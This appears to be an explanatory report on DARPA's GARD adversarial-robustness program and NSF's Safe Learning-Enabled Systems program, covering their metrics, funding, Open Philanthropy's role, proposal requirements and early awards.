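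For audio and video, the final DIBD target of 100 could be met only if the existing defense recovered less than 1 percent of the lost accuracy. If an attack lowered accuracy by 80 points, that defense would have to restore less than 0.8 of a point. DARPA presumably expected the existing defenses to be almost useless. It noted that there was far less research on audio attacks than on image attacks, and that nobody had published a physical attack on an audio system or a defense against one.

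Dividing by such a small number also makes the score unstable. If an audio model's accuracy under attack is 10 percent with no defense, 10.5 percent with the existing defense and 60 percent with the new one, the DIBD is 0.50/0.005, or 100. If the existing defense had instead scored 11 percent, the DIBD would be 50. In a test with a few thousand recordings, a difference of half a point could easily be chance. Even with a high DIBD, the new defense may protect the model too little. If the model was 90 percent accurate without an attack, the new defense's DFOM is 0.625, too low even for the second phase.

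DARPA tried to allow for chance by having teams report the spread of scores across random samples of inputs. Its requirement that the targets be "in the 90th percentile" of those scores was unclear. DARPA probably meant that nine samples out of ten should reach the target, but read literally, the rule could mean that one in ten was enough.

Neither score includes the defended model's accuracy when nobody is attacking. A defense could therefore reduce that accuracy without hurting its score, and defenses often do reduce it, as the RobustBench ranking of defended image classifiers shows. DARPA planned to consider other measures, including computing time, energy use and errors in detecting attacks. It also acknowledged that a defense could beat its target and still be too expensive to use.

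### Performers and funding

GARD had about 15 partners, according to Bruce Draper, who had taken over as program manager by 2021. In *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast episode, Draper said that universities were doing most of the work. They developed most of the defensive algorithms, while companies and other nonacademic organizations did most of the work on testing. Foreign universities could also apply, and IBM's contribution included a team in Ireland.

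The University of Maryland won $3.1 million, according to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an announcement from its Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS). The researchers wanted defenses that did well in experiments and came with a mathematical proof that certain attacks could not succeed. Such proofs resemble the verification work in Assured Autonomy. They typically cover changes to the input up to a stated size, so an attacker who makes a different kind of change can still succeed.

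Intel led a team with Georgia Tech under a four-year award that the company described only as "multimillion-dollar". The team worked on object detection using what Intel called coherence techniques, which check whether the parts of a scene make sense together. For example, a sticker may cause a network to mistake a stop sign for a bird, but the supposed bird would still be attached to a pole at an intersection.

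GARD's total cost is harder to establish. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the program in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to budget documents cited in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. DARPA was winding the program down by then, so it may have spent more in earlier years. The 2024 request was less than half of what DARPA sought for Assured Autonomy in 2020, when that program was fully under way.

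### Tools for testing defenses

GARD's clearest result is a set of public resources. DARPA (2021) released four of them in December 2021, two years into the program. Researchers from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and two contractors, MITRE and Two Six Technologies, worked on them.

Armory, the testbed, runs known attacks against a defended model that a researcher supplies, in a scenario the researcher chooses, and other people can repeat the tests. The field had lacked this repeatability. If two groups test their defenses with different attacks, data and limits on the attacker, readers cannot tell from their accuracy figures which defense is better. Draper said that Armory was meant for people who test and evaluate AI systems, including systems that an organization has bought from someone else.

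The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of attacks and defenses for software developers, and Armory uses many of its components. ART began outside GARD, and DARPA paid to develop it further, so the program deserves only part of the credit. ART also covers attacks that steal a model or extract information about its training data, which DARPA had excluded from GARD's own research.

APRICOT is a dataset for studying adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene to confuse a system that detects objects. Researchers can use it to compare defenses against physical attacks without printing and photographing new patches. This fits GARD's original interest in such attacks.

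Google contributed a collection of defenses that do not work. Each is based on a common idea in the field, and students of the subject can practice finding out why it fails. DARPA called them "test dummies". Researchers had wasted a good deal of effort on defenses they believed worked against many attacks, only to find that a slight variation defeated them, and the collection addresses this problem. Draper compared the approach to cryptography, where publishing a method and inviting others to break it has led to stronger methods.

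These tools could improve research even if every GARD defense fell short of its target, because researchers who test their work badly can't tell which ideas are worth pursuing. University groups could also reuse the tools after their awards ended. But DARPA had asked for working defenses as well as a way to measure robustness, and even a good testbed provides only the measurement.

### No published scores

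The call required testbed developers to deliver their test results and all performers to file quarterly technical reports, so DARPA may have a full set of DFOM and DIBD scores. But no results against the targets appear to be public. DARPA's summary of GARD lists the tools but gives no scores, and its 2021 release gives none either.

Published results from outside the program give a rough idea of how ambitious the DFOM targets were. The attacks in RobustBench usually drive an undefended model's accuracy close to zero, so P can be set to zero. If N is the best undefended model's accuracy on clean images, the most robust CIFAR-10 entry has a DFOM of 0.7528/0.995, or about 0.76. That would pass GARD's second-phase target for images but fall well short of 0.95. The ranking's latest entries date from 2024, the year GARD was due to end, and its test used small digital images, with no stickers, poisoned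 data or multiple sensors. GARD's teams therefore seem unlikely to have reached 0.95 across the harder scenarios DARPA had planned, though they could have done so in some.

In the podcast, Draper called the contest between attackers and defenders a game of cat and mouse and doubted that anyone could find "one defense that will be perfect forever". He hoped developers would build their systems on ART, so that when somebody found a new attack, the community could write a defense and distribute it quickly, as software companies do with security updates. This aim is sensible, but much more modest than the general defenses DARPA had asked for in 2019.

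DARPA gave some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's report of a public interview with Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD. The interview, CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), took place on March 27, 2024. The Pentagon had set up the receiving office in 2022 to speed its adoption of AI, and the office could adapt the open-source versions of the tools for military use. Turek described GARD's defenses as "state-of-the-art" but gave no figures in the remarks that DefenseScoop quoted. The transfer shows that another office was willing to take the tools, but it is little evidence of how well they protect a particular system.

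A year later, DARPA (2025) told prospective applicants to another program, SABER, that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems were "unknown" and that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. SABER would build a team of attackers to test such systems with physical tricks, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare. GARD had deliberately avoided military systems, so filling this gap was not part of its task. But after more than four years of work on defenses, the Pentagon still lacked good evidence of how much it needed them.

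### "Safety" for the public, "deception" for applicants

GARD's 52-page call for proposals never uses the word "safety". It uses "unsafe" once, in a sentence that describes recognizing attacks and "identifying unsafe situations" as parts of a defense. Otherwise DARPA wrote about deception, attacks, vulnerability, defense and robustness. These are computer security terms, and they suited a program that assumed an intelligent opponent.

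The press release, by contrast, presented the problem as one of safety. DARPA published it on February 6, 2019, the day it briefed prospective applicants and six days before it issued the call. The release described a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign and accelerates through the intersection, and called such attacks an "acute safety challenge". Siegelmann added, "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived." DARPA's 2021 release again called the problem a "safety challenge".

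Some performers did the same. In a press release quoted by the trade publication Dataversity, Intel described the project as an effort to improve cybersecurity, then explained its importance in terms of "stability, safety and security". For a self-driving car, there may be no need to choose between the language of security and that of safety, because a misread sign endangers the driver whether the cause is a prankster's sticker or mud.

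But applicants had little reason to mention safety. DARPA judged proposals first on scientific and technical merit, then on their contribution to its mission, and last on whether the costs were realistic. It asked defense teams what was new in their algorithm, why it should work and how it would handle physical attacks. Proposals were limited to 25 pages, so discussing safety would have left less room for these answers.

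Budget documents show the same division between DARPA's programs. DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) gives the purpose of Assured Autonomy as guaranteeing "safety properties in uncertain environments". Later budget documents, quoted by DefenseScoop, describe GARD's goal as systems "suitable for use in adversarial environments". DARPA evidently knew how to ask Congress for money for safety research but did not describe GARD that way.

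GARD is therefore weak evidence that federal money pushed robustness researchers to adopt the language of safety. It paid them to keep working on adversarial attacks under a name they already used. At most, the program's publicity gave them an official statement that such attacks were a safety problem, four years before NSF invited proposals on safe learning-enabled systems. Researchers could quote that statement in later applications without changing their research.

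Whether the statement was true depended on what the model was used for. Draper pointed out that most AI systems of the time were not safety-critical, and thought this was one reason Silicon Valley had done so little work on defenses. Nobody dies if an attacker ruins a film recommendation, but Draper called disabling a car's brakes "a completely different story". Unlike Assured Autonomy, GARD did not tie its research to vehicles. It tested models on images, sound and video, and left others to decide whether to use them where lives were at stake.

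## How did a private foundation come to co-fund a National Science Foundation safety program?

NSF posted the call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) on February 27, 2023, with the logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures below its own. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Open Philanthropy recommended grants for it to make. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the program, which NSF planned at $20 million. NSF alone decided which proposals to fund, but people outside NSF helped start the program, and parts of the call closely match a 2021 paper on machine-learning safety.

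### A year of negotiation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, wrote in February 2023 that the call followed a year of negotiation. He thanked Open Philanthropy and described its support as essential. By his account, the talks began in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, so the program did not start as a response to ChatGPT.

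The Center for AI Safety (2023) later wrote that it had "helped initiate and advise" the NSF fund. The claim appeared in a year-end newsletter that ended with an appeal for donations, so the center had a reason to overstate its involvement. No other outside organization appears to have claimed such a role.

Open Philanthropy also funded the adviser, the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists a recommended grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* lists another $1.43 million in February 2023, the month of the NSF call, for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness and competition prizes. Together these grants exceed the donation to NSF. The donor and the adviser were therefore not independent of each other, although nothing public ties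 either grant to the NSF program.

Open Philanthropy filed its grant to the NSF under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" but described the purpose more modestly, as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. An engineer who certifies aircraft software could have supported that purpose without sharing the donor's worries about advanced AI.

NSF did not break down the $20 million in its call. If the total included the donation, NSF put in $15 million, or three dollars for each private one. That ratio probably overstates how much NSF spending the donation attracted, since NSF was already funding work on cyber-physical systems with learned components and might have spent some of the $15 million on similar research anyway.

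### What the partners could see

NSF ran the peer review and made the awards. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe the review, but they had access to the proposals, panel summaries and anonymized reviews. NSF would also share information from the winners' annual and final reports.

The partners' employees could not take part in a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. This rule prevented the donor from using proposals to signal its favorites to reviewers. People who merely held Open Philanthropy grants could still apply.

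Grant recipients had to acknowledge the partners in their reports and publications. NSF's sample wording credited Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures with providing funds to NSF, which then made the grant. Laboratories therefore had no separate agreement with the donor and did not have to report to it separately.

Access to the proposals was probably the most useful thing the partners received. Open Philanthropy made its own grants in the same field, and it could now see which academics wanted to work on safety, what they proposed and what expert reviewers thought, including for proposals that NSF rejected. The call did not limit how the partners could use this information, though a separate agreement may have.

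### The earlier program with Amazon

NSF and Amazon had started a program on fairness in AI four years before SLES. NSF's Henry Kautz said each intended to provide about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The first call offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects. The program funded 21 projects in its first two years, according to Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*.

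The terms in the first Amazon call, from NSF (2019), differed from those for SLES in almost every respect.

| | Fairness in AI | SLES |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's contribution | About $10 million of $20 million | $5 million toward a planned $20 million |
| Route of the partner's money | A separate agreement with each winner | Through NSF |
| Access to peer review | None; NSF shared only summary figures | Could observe, and see proposals and unattributed reviews |
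| Reports from winners | Amazon could require its own but did not receive NSF's | NSF shared information from its reports |
| Rights to inventions | A royalty-free license | None set out in the call |
| Part in the research | Amazon staff could advise winners who agreed to it | Employees barred from proposals |

Amazon had less access to the selection process than Open Philanthropy later did, but it had more access to the winners and their results. Winners had to attend two meetings a year, one of them at Amazon in Seattle.

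Critics objected that Amazon would be paying for research on problems in its own products. Academics had reported that its face-analysis software was worse at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin, and Amazon disputed their methods. Sarah T. Roberts of UCLA compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house, according to Government Technology's *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*. Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington said researchers avoiding a conflict of interest might have to forgo the one federal program designed for their subject.

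Weber also warned that Amazon would learn which researchers and institutions had applied. The call for proposals does not support this, because NSF promised Amazon only the number of proposals and organizations, a breakdown of ratings, and details of the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures did get the kind of access Weber feared. But they also followed the advice that VentureBeat quoted Weber as giving Amazon: "Just give money to the National Science Foundation."

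The program also had defenders. Weber's colleague Bill Howe called it "really quite huge" for a neglected subject. NSF spokesman Robert Margetta said the program's structure protected the research's independence and gave Amazon no competitive advantage. NSF wrote in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* that researchers and companies had seen the same problem and agreed to combine their strengths, and that the results would be publicly available.

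Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected more broadly, writing in *Nature* that companies "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on how their systems affect society, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019). In a written reply that appears in AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), NSF repeated that Amazon would not help select proposals and that the results would be open. It also noted that many other agencies and companies had made fairness in AI a priority. Only this last point addressed Benkler's concern about framing, since it implied that Amazon had not invented the topic.

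Open Philanthropy had no face-recognition product for researchers to criticize, so SLES did not raise the same commercial conflict. The foundation could still influence how research was framed, because it had a definite view of which AI risks deserved attention and was paying to have more people study them.

### Where the wording came from

Some of the language in NSF's call closely resembles *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a research agenda for the field. The closest matches are in the opening paragraphs of the call's synopsis and introduction.

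| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, 2021 | SLES call, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Systems are "rapidly increasing in size", "acquiring new capabilities" and "increasingly deployed in high-stakes settings" | Systems "rapidly increase in size", "acquire new capabilities" and go into use "in high-stakes settings" |
| The field should look "beyond just accuracy, speed, and scalability" | Safety takes "more than improving accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" |
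| Models are "trained and tested pointwise", which does little to assess "coverage" | Models are "evaluated pointwise", and "static coverage provides only limited assurance" |
| Robustness to "tail risks" and "unknown unknowns" | Resilience to "tail-risks" and "unknown unknowns" |
| "Competent errors", in which an agent carries out the wrong routine | "Competently achieving unintended objectives" |

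The first row is the strongest evidence of borrowing. Both texts make the same three observations in the same order, in nearly the same words, and then immediately state that safety is important. The word "pointwise", which here means checking a model one example at a time, is also an unusual choice. "Tail risks" and "unknown unknowns" are much weaker evidence because both terms are common in finance and engineering.

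Other parts of the call, such as its demands for end-to-end guarantees and stated assumptions about the environment, read like control engineering and formal verification. Assured Autonomy had used much the same approach, and the term "learning-enabled" probably came from there too. Hendrycks and colleagues encouraged work on certifying models against attack, but they did not require safety research to provide end-to-end guarantees for whole systems.

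NSF also left out much of the paper's agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which included using machine learning for cyberdefense and forecasting. The call covered the first two at length. It touched on alignment in the phrase about unintended objectives, but did not ask for research on teaching models human values. NSF also excluded work on securing systems against adversaries, which Hendrycks and colleagues had treated as one of the two main parts of robustness.

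### Who drafted it

No known public document names the person who drafted the call. NSF published it and listed four program directors from three of its computing divisions as contacts. It described the program as building on the "joint goals" of NSF and its two partners. Hendrycks, the paper's first author, directed the organization that advised on the fund. He had also held fellowships from both NSF and Open Philanthropy, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

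The most likely explanation is that Hendrycks or a colleague supplied some of the opening language during the negotiations and that NSF staff wrote most of the engineering requirements. But this is an inference, and someone at NSF or Open Philanthropy could have adapted the paper without help, since it had been public for 17 months.

The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) emphasizes different origins for SLES. It came out of a February 2025 workshop that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organized for SLES researchers and others working on AI safety. The report calls the need for safe operation in control and robotics the "catalyst" for SLES, and adds that most of the program's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. This is compatible with Hendrycks's account of the negotiations, since NSF may have agreed to a safety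 program partly because it already knew many engineers who could do the work.

The workshop report also repeats the call's line about accuracy, efficiency and scalability almost word for word. The phrase probably began in a machine-learning paper, and the federal call brought it into a document about the work of control engineers. This is good evidence that a call can spread wording, but weak evidence that anyone's research changed, because people often copy a program's official description when they write about it.

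### Did the donor steer public science?

The argument that the donation influenced NSF's priorities starts with the choice of topic. Reviewers for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program could reject poor proposals, but they could not fund even an excellent proposal on another subject. NSF's control of selection therefore protects applicants from favoritism, but it does not show that NSF chose the subject independently. Reviewers also had to apply criteria specific to the SLES call, after a negotiation that involved the donor. If the program would not have existed without the donation, $5 million of private money redirected as much as $15 million of public money.

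NSF could easily have refused the donation, which equaled about 0.06 percent of its nearly $8.1 billion budget in fiscal year 2019. AI safety was already a federal priority on paper, since the government's 2016 research strategy had covered even long-term concerns about advanced AI. The final call for proposals also differed from Open Philanthropy's agenda. It did not mention catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and its demand for rigorous guarantees favored engineers who might never have thought about such risk.

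Open Philanthropy also gave up some control by working through NSF. It could have picked researchers itself and funded them directly, as it did elsewhere, with no public call or federal peer review. In exchange, it probably reached professors who would apply to NSF but not to a foundation concerned with advanced AI.

The partners therefore seem to have had little influence over who won grants, but a good deal over whether NSF created a separate program with "safe" in its title. The extent of that influence depends on what NSF would have done without them. Hendrycks's remark that the money was essential suggests that NSF would not have created the program, but Hendrycks helped arrange it, and no NSF official appears to have confirmed this publicly. NSF might otherwise have funded some of the same engineers through its cyber-physical systems program, where they would have had less reason to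 open their proposals by discussing the growing size and capabilities of AI.

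## What did the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call make applicants write?

Every proposal to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) had to contain four sections headed "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation". NSF would return any proposal that lacked one of them without review. It also told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES:" and reviewers to judge the four sections. An applicant could meet some of these requirements by adding a few paragraphs, but others called for research that many machine-learning laboratories had never done, such as working out what a car should do once its camera becomes unreliable. NSF excluded research on defending models against attackers, such as the work in DARPA's GARD program.

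### The four headings

The whole project description could run to 15 pages. Under "Components", applicants described the parts of their system and explained why those parts suited it. For a self-driving car, they might explain that the brakes don't need a learned network but the camera does, because nobody can write rules for recognizing a pedestrian.

Under "Rationale", applicants had to explain in plain language what "end-to-end" safety meant for the system and why it was critical. An end-to-end property covers the whole chain from sensor to action. For example, "the car stops at least a meter short of the pedestrian on 999 approaches out of 1,000" is an end-to-end property, while "the network recognizes 98 percent of pedestrians" describes only one component. Applicants could base the property on mathematics, with error bounds, or on experiments. NSF conceded that verifying safety for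 every possible input might be impossible, and expected much of the evidence to come from systematically generated data on realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions.

In the two-part "Safety Plan", applicants first listed the environmental assumptions under which the property would hold, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below 30 miles per hour. They then described a technique, at least partly automated or interactive, for establishing how far the system satisfied the property. NSF asked about the "degree" of safety, so the answer could be a measured rate rather than a pass or fail.

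"Validation" was a plan for checking that the technique worked. NSF wanted "rigorous (as opposed to ad-hoc)" simulation, prototyping and integration with a real system, which could be a scaled-down one. If a simulator gives a car better brakes than the real one has, the simulated car can pass tests that the real one would fail.

NSF offered Foundation awards of up to $800,000 for up to three years, and Synergy awards of $800,001 to $1.5 million for up to four years. A Synergy proposal had to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system, or NSF would return it. For each of two deadlines, NSF planned up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards, which at the maximum budgets would use all of the $10 million it had set aside for the year.

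Reviewers also applied NSF's two usual criteria, intellectual merit and benefit to society, so a proposal with all the right headings could still be rejected for weak science. But the check for headings came first, and it required no understanding of the research. The timetable also favored existing work, because the first deadline, May 26, 2023, came 88 days after NSF posted the call and left little time to plan a new line of research.

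The call also contained sentences that applicants could reuse. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* gives the public abstract of an award to Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech that began in October 2024. The abstract repeats a 31-word sentence from the call, changing only "high-stakes" operating environments to "complex" ones. Its first three sentences also follow the call closely. The research plan that comes later draws on control theory, multi-agent systems, and formal methods. NSF staff can edit abstracts, so the applicants may not have copied the wording themselves, but the published abstract presents NSF's account of why safety matters as the project's own.

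### What counted as safety

NSF's list of "notions of safety" began with robustness. It also included reliability under uncertainty, resilience to tail risks (rare events with severe consequences), safe generalization to unfamiliar settings, and reliability when people make mistakes. The list was open-ended, and NSF also welcomed work on monitoring systems or inspecting a model's internal logic.

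In both the call and its webinar for applicants, NSF covered "silent failures" as well as crashes and wrong predictions. Silent failures include a model reporting unjustified confidence about inputs unlike its training data, and a system competently achieving an objective nobody intended. The systems could come from medicine, criminal justice or finance as well as from robotics. NSF also admitted "foundational" learned systems that other people might later adapt to many uses, which would cover a large language model.

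Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions involved, explained the program to Federal News Network by comparing software to bridges and airplanes. Engineers try to keep metal fatigue from making a bridge less safe over time. Littman hoped that a learning system would instead improve as it received more data.

Researchers studying distribution shift could accurately call their work safety research, since robustness was the first item on NSF's list. But NSF excluded proposals to apply existing machine-learning methods without addressing characteristics such as robustness, uncertainty or changing conditions. It also excluded proposals about learning-enabled systems that did not "simultaneously focus on their safety".

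### The accuracy clause

NSF also excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. For example, training a larger vision network on more photographs will probably make a car safer, because the network will miss fewer pedestrians, but NSF did not want to fund that work under this program.

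Dan Hendrycks, announcing the call online, described this clause as explicitly excluding research with high "capabilities externalities". In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term for increases in a model's general abilities that are a side effect of safety work. They argue that greater ability can make a model either safer or more dangerous, so safety researchers should measure both safety and general ability, and try to improve safety without improving general ability much.

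Their example is detecting unfamiliar images, which more accurate ordinary image classifiers also tend to do better. If each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of detection performance, a method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection has only followed the trend. Adding the same two points of detection without changing accuracy would make the model safer than models of that accuracy usually are.

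A reader of the announcement disputed the claim about NSF's clause. The reader interpreted the clause as excluding only work that makes a system safer by removing incompetence that standard tests already measure. On that reading, it did not clearly exclude work that improves a model's awareness of its own situation, or tools for understanding models that turn out to help more with capability than with safety.

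The reader's interpretation fits the text better. "Primarily" and "downstream" describe how a project makes a system safer and do not limit what else the project may do. A method that directly reduced a danger could be eligible even if it also made the model much more capable. NSF even invited methods for "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". Hendrycks had followed the negotiations and may have known the clause's purpose, but applicants and reviewers had to go by what NSF published.

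### No adversaries

The last exclusion in the call read, "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope." Four years earlier, DARPA had excluded "general noise robustness" from GARD, so the two programs covered roughly opposite halves of robustness research. A laboratory that studied how a sticker can disguise a stop sign could apply to GARD but not to SLES. SLES was open to work on how snow hides a stop sign, which had no obvious place in GARD.

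So only research on unintended failures could enter NSF's safety program as it stood, even though DARPA had presented attacks as a safety problem in its publicity and Good Ventures was supporting a workshop on them.

NSF gave no reason for the exclusion. It may have wanted to avoid overlap, since Littman mentioned that NSF had other programs for problems in AI and computer security. If so, the rule reflects how NSF divides its budget more than any judgment about whether attacks are a safety problem. Either way, a group whose GARD money was running out could not qualify just by retitling its old project.

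Some kinds of research on attacks were easier than others to present as safety work. A proof that no small change to an image will alter a network's answer holds whether an attacker or a dirty lens causes the change. An applicant could therefore leave out the attacker and call this worst-case analysis, which suited NSF's request for pessimistic test conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested in their 2021 research agenda that building systems for the worst an adversary could do might help them withstand rare natural events. One of the first awards NSF announced went to a University of Virginia project that uses adversarial scenarios as a tool to stress-test driving software, with the aim of preventing crashes in traffic. An applicant would have found it much harder to leave the attacker out of a proposal on defenses against poisoned training data, because someone has to poison the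 data.

Attacks returned as a topic at the February 2025 workshop for SLES investigators and other researchers, which was meant to "broaden the scope of SLES", according to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*. One of the four working groups dealt entirely with attacks and defenses, and the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), lists safety "with respect to adversaries" as one of three main kinds of safety. The report also criticizes much existing work on attacks as artificial, because researchers usually limit the attacker to tiny changes in an image, while the disturbances that matter in practice include rain, fog and objects that people have altered. Because outsiders took part in the workshop, the report does not prove that SLES investigators had wanted attacks included all along.

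Unlike GARD, NSF had no rule against defenses that only detect attacks, but applicants who proposed only a detector would have struggled to describe an end-to-end property.

### One proposal, written twice

In one invented proposal, a laboratory has built a detector for camera images that differ from a driving system's training data. It scores each image, and unfamiliar images should get higher scores.

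In an ordinary machine-learning proposal, the laboratory would explain that vision networks trained in clear weather make confident mistakes in snow. It would promise to test the detector on a mixture of clear and snowy images and raise a standard measure, AUROC, from 0.90 to 0.95, and it might not mention brakes. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen snowy image a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one.

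*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a high AUROC can mislead people about safety. It says researchers should judge a monitor by how well it catches the model's errors, whether or not the images are unfamiliar. Suppose the vision network gets 200 of 10,000 clear images wrong and 100 of 1,000 snowy images wrong. A perfect snow detector would flag all 1,000 snowy images, but it would catch only 100 of the 300 errors and raise 900 needless alarms.

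A warning does not by itself make a robot safe. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) points out that a robot must always choose some action, even when a monitor reports that one of its components has become unreliable. A later review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), found that most studies examine how unfamiliar data affects the learned component, but not what then happens to the whole system.

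To apply to SLES, the laboratory would have to rewrite its proposal along these lines.

| Part | Ordinary version | SLES version | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Detecting Unfamiliar Driving Scenes | SLES: Safe Driving in Unfamiliar Conditions | Wording |
| Components | A vision network and a detector | Adds the brakes, the wheel sensors and a campus delivery vehicle, and explains why the vision has to be learned | Mostly wording, if the laboratory can borrow a vehicle |
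| Rationale | Snow confuses vision networks | "When the network misjudges a distance by more than a meter, the vehicle still avoids a collision at least 95 times in 100" | The case for its importance is wording; choosing the one-meter limit takes analysis |
| Safety Plan | None | Assumes campus roads, low speeds, working brakes and weather like that in the trials; sets an alarm threshold; adds a way to stop without the camera | New research |
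| Validation | AUROC on stored images | Simulated trips, then real ones, with counts of collisions, missed failures and needless stops | New experiments |

A single line in the Safety Plan, such as the alarm threshold, can involve a lot of work. The laboratory runs trial trips in bad weather until it has 199 on which the network misjudged a distance by more than a meter. It records the detector's score at the first such error on each of those trips, then sets the alarm to sound at any score equal to or above the tenth lowest. On a new trip with such an error, in similar conditions, the score at the first error is equally likely to take any of 200 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 10/200, or 5 percent. The laboratory uses only one score per trip because successive images from the same trip are too alike to count as separate evidence.

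Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, used a more elaborate version of this method. They simulated an aircraft that steered along a runway using a vision network trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs, the network's estimates deteriorated at once and the aircraft left the runway every time. Their solution combines a calibrated alarm with a controller that always keeps a safe fallback available. They proved that

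P(safe for the whole trip) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D

Here δ is the risk the designer chooses to accept and n is the number of recorded failures. D measures how much failures in use differ from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. With 199 recorded failures, a δ of 5 percent and a D of 0, the guarantee is 94.5 percent. A stricter guarantee requires more recorded failures. To keep the total risk to 1 in 1,000, a team would need more than 999, or the alarm would have to sound all the time.

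D is the weak point because nobody can put a tight limit on it without further assumptions, and it grows if the weather in use is unlike the weather in the trials. The guarantee therefore depends on the Safety Plan's assumption about weather, even though that assumption looks like a formality.

The fallback needs research too, because stopping can be dangerous. In another of Sinha and colleagues' simulations, a drone had to cross a road and could lose its vision on the way. With a controller that searched for a landing place only after the failure, the drone came down on the road. Sinha and colleagues' controller made the drone slow down and wait until it had found a path that would let it reach the far side safely even without vision. The invented delivery vehicle would likewise have to drive more cautiously all the time, so that it could always stop without its camera.

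The rewriting also changes the role of the laboratory's original idea, the detector. Sinha and colleagues' guarantee holds however bad the detector is, but a useless one would give much the same scores during failures as at any other time, so the alarm would sound constantly and the vehicle would hardly move. A better detector makes the vehicle more useful by reducing needless stops. Most of the assurance comes from the calibration and the fallback, which the ordinary proposal did not include.

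NASA helped fund Sinha and colleagues' research, so some robotics groups were already doing this kind of work without prompting from SLES. Such a group could have met most of NSF's requirements by rearranging its plans under the four headings, but to apply for a Synergy award it would also have needed an experiment on a real system. A laboratory that only tested image classifiers would have had to find a vehicle and a partner who knew control engineering. If it applied for a Foundation award, it would have had to pay for both out of at most $800,000 over three years. It might have been tempted to describe the fallback vaguely and spend the money on its detector. NSF's check for missing headings would not have caught this, so only the reviewers could have rejected the proposal.

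## Who won the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, and what did they study?

On October 31, 2023, NSF announced the first awards under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), giving $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most winners wanted to make vehicles, robots or power systems safer, using methods from control engineering, formal verification or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A second round in 2024 was more varied. Over both rounds, the program mainly gave engineers who already worked on safety more money and a new name for their work. A few robustness researchers also won awards, and their projects are the best evidence that the program reached beyond those engineers.

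### The first 11 projects

| Institutions | Subject | Main type of method |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | A supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes | Control and verification |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | Power systems in rare or unexpected events | Control and verification |
| Illinois, South Carolina | Data-enabled Simplex, a backup for learned control | Control and verification |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | Balancing safety against the need to collect data | Control and verification |
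| Nebraska, Augusta | Assessing the safety of whole autonomous systems | Control and verification |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Learning that accounts for the spread of possible outcomes | Reinforcement learning |
| Pennsylvania | Robots that learn from camera images under a formal specification | Reinforcement learning |
| Virginia | Rare scenarios that make driving software fail | Reinforcement learning |
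| Wisconsin | Spotting data unlike the training data | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Harvard | Checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT | Generative models |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verifying and enforcing limits on generated sequences | Generative models |

Some projects could fit in two categories. For example, Pennsylvania's robot project combines reinforcement learning with formal methods, and UCLA and Illinois apply verification to generative models. But eight of the 11 projects clearly concern systems that act in the physical world or the methods for controlling them.

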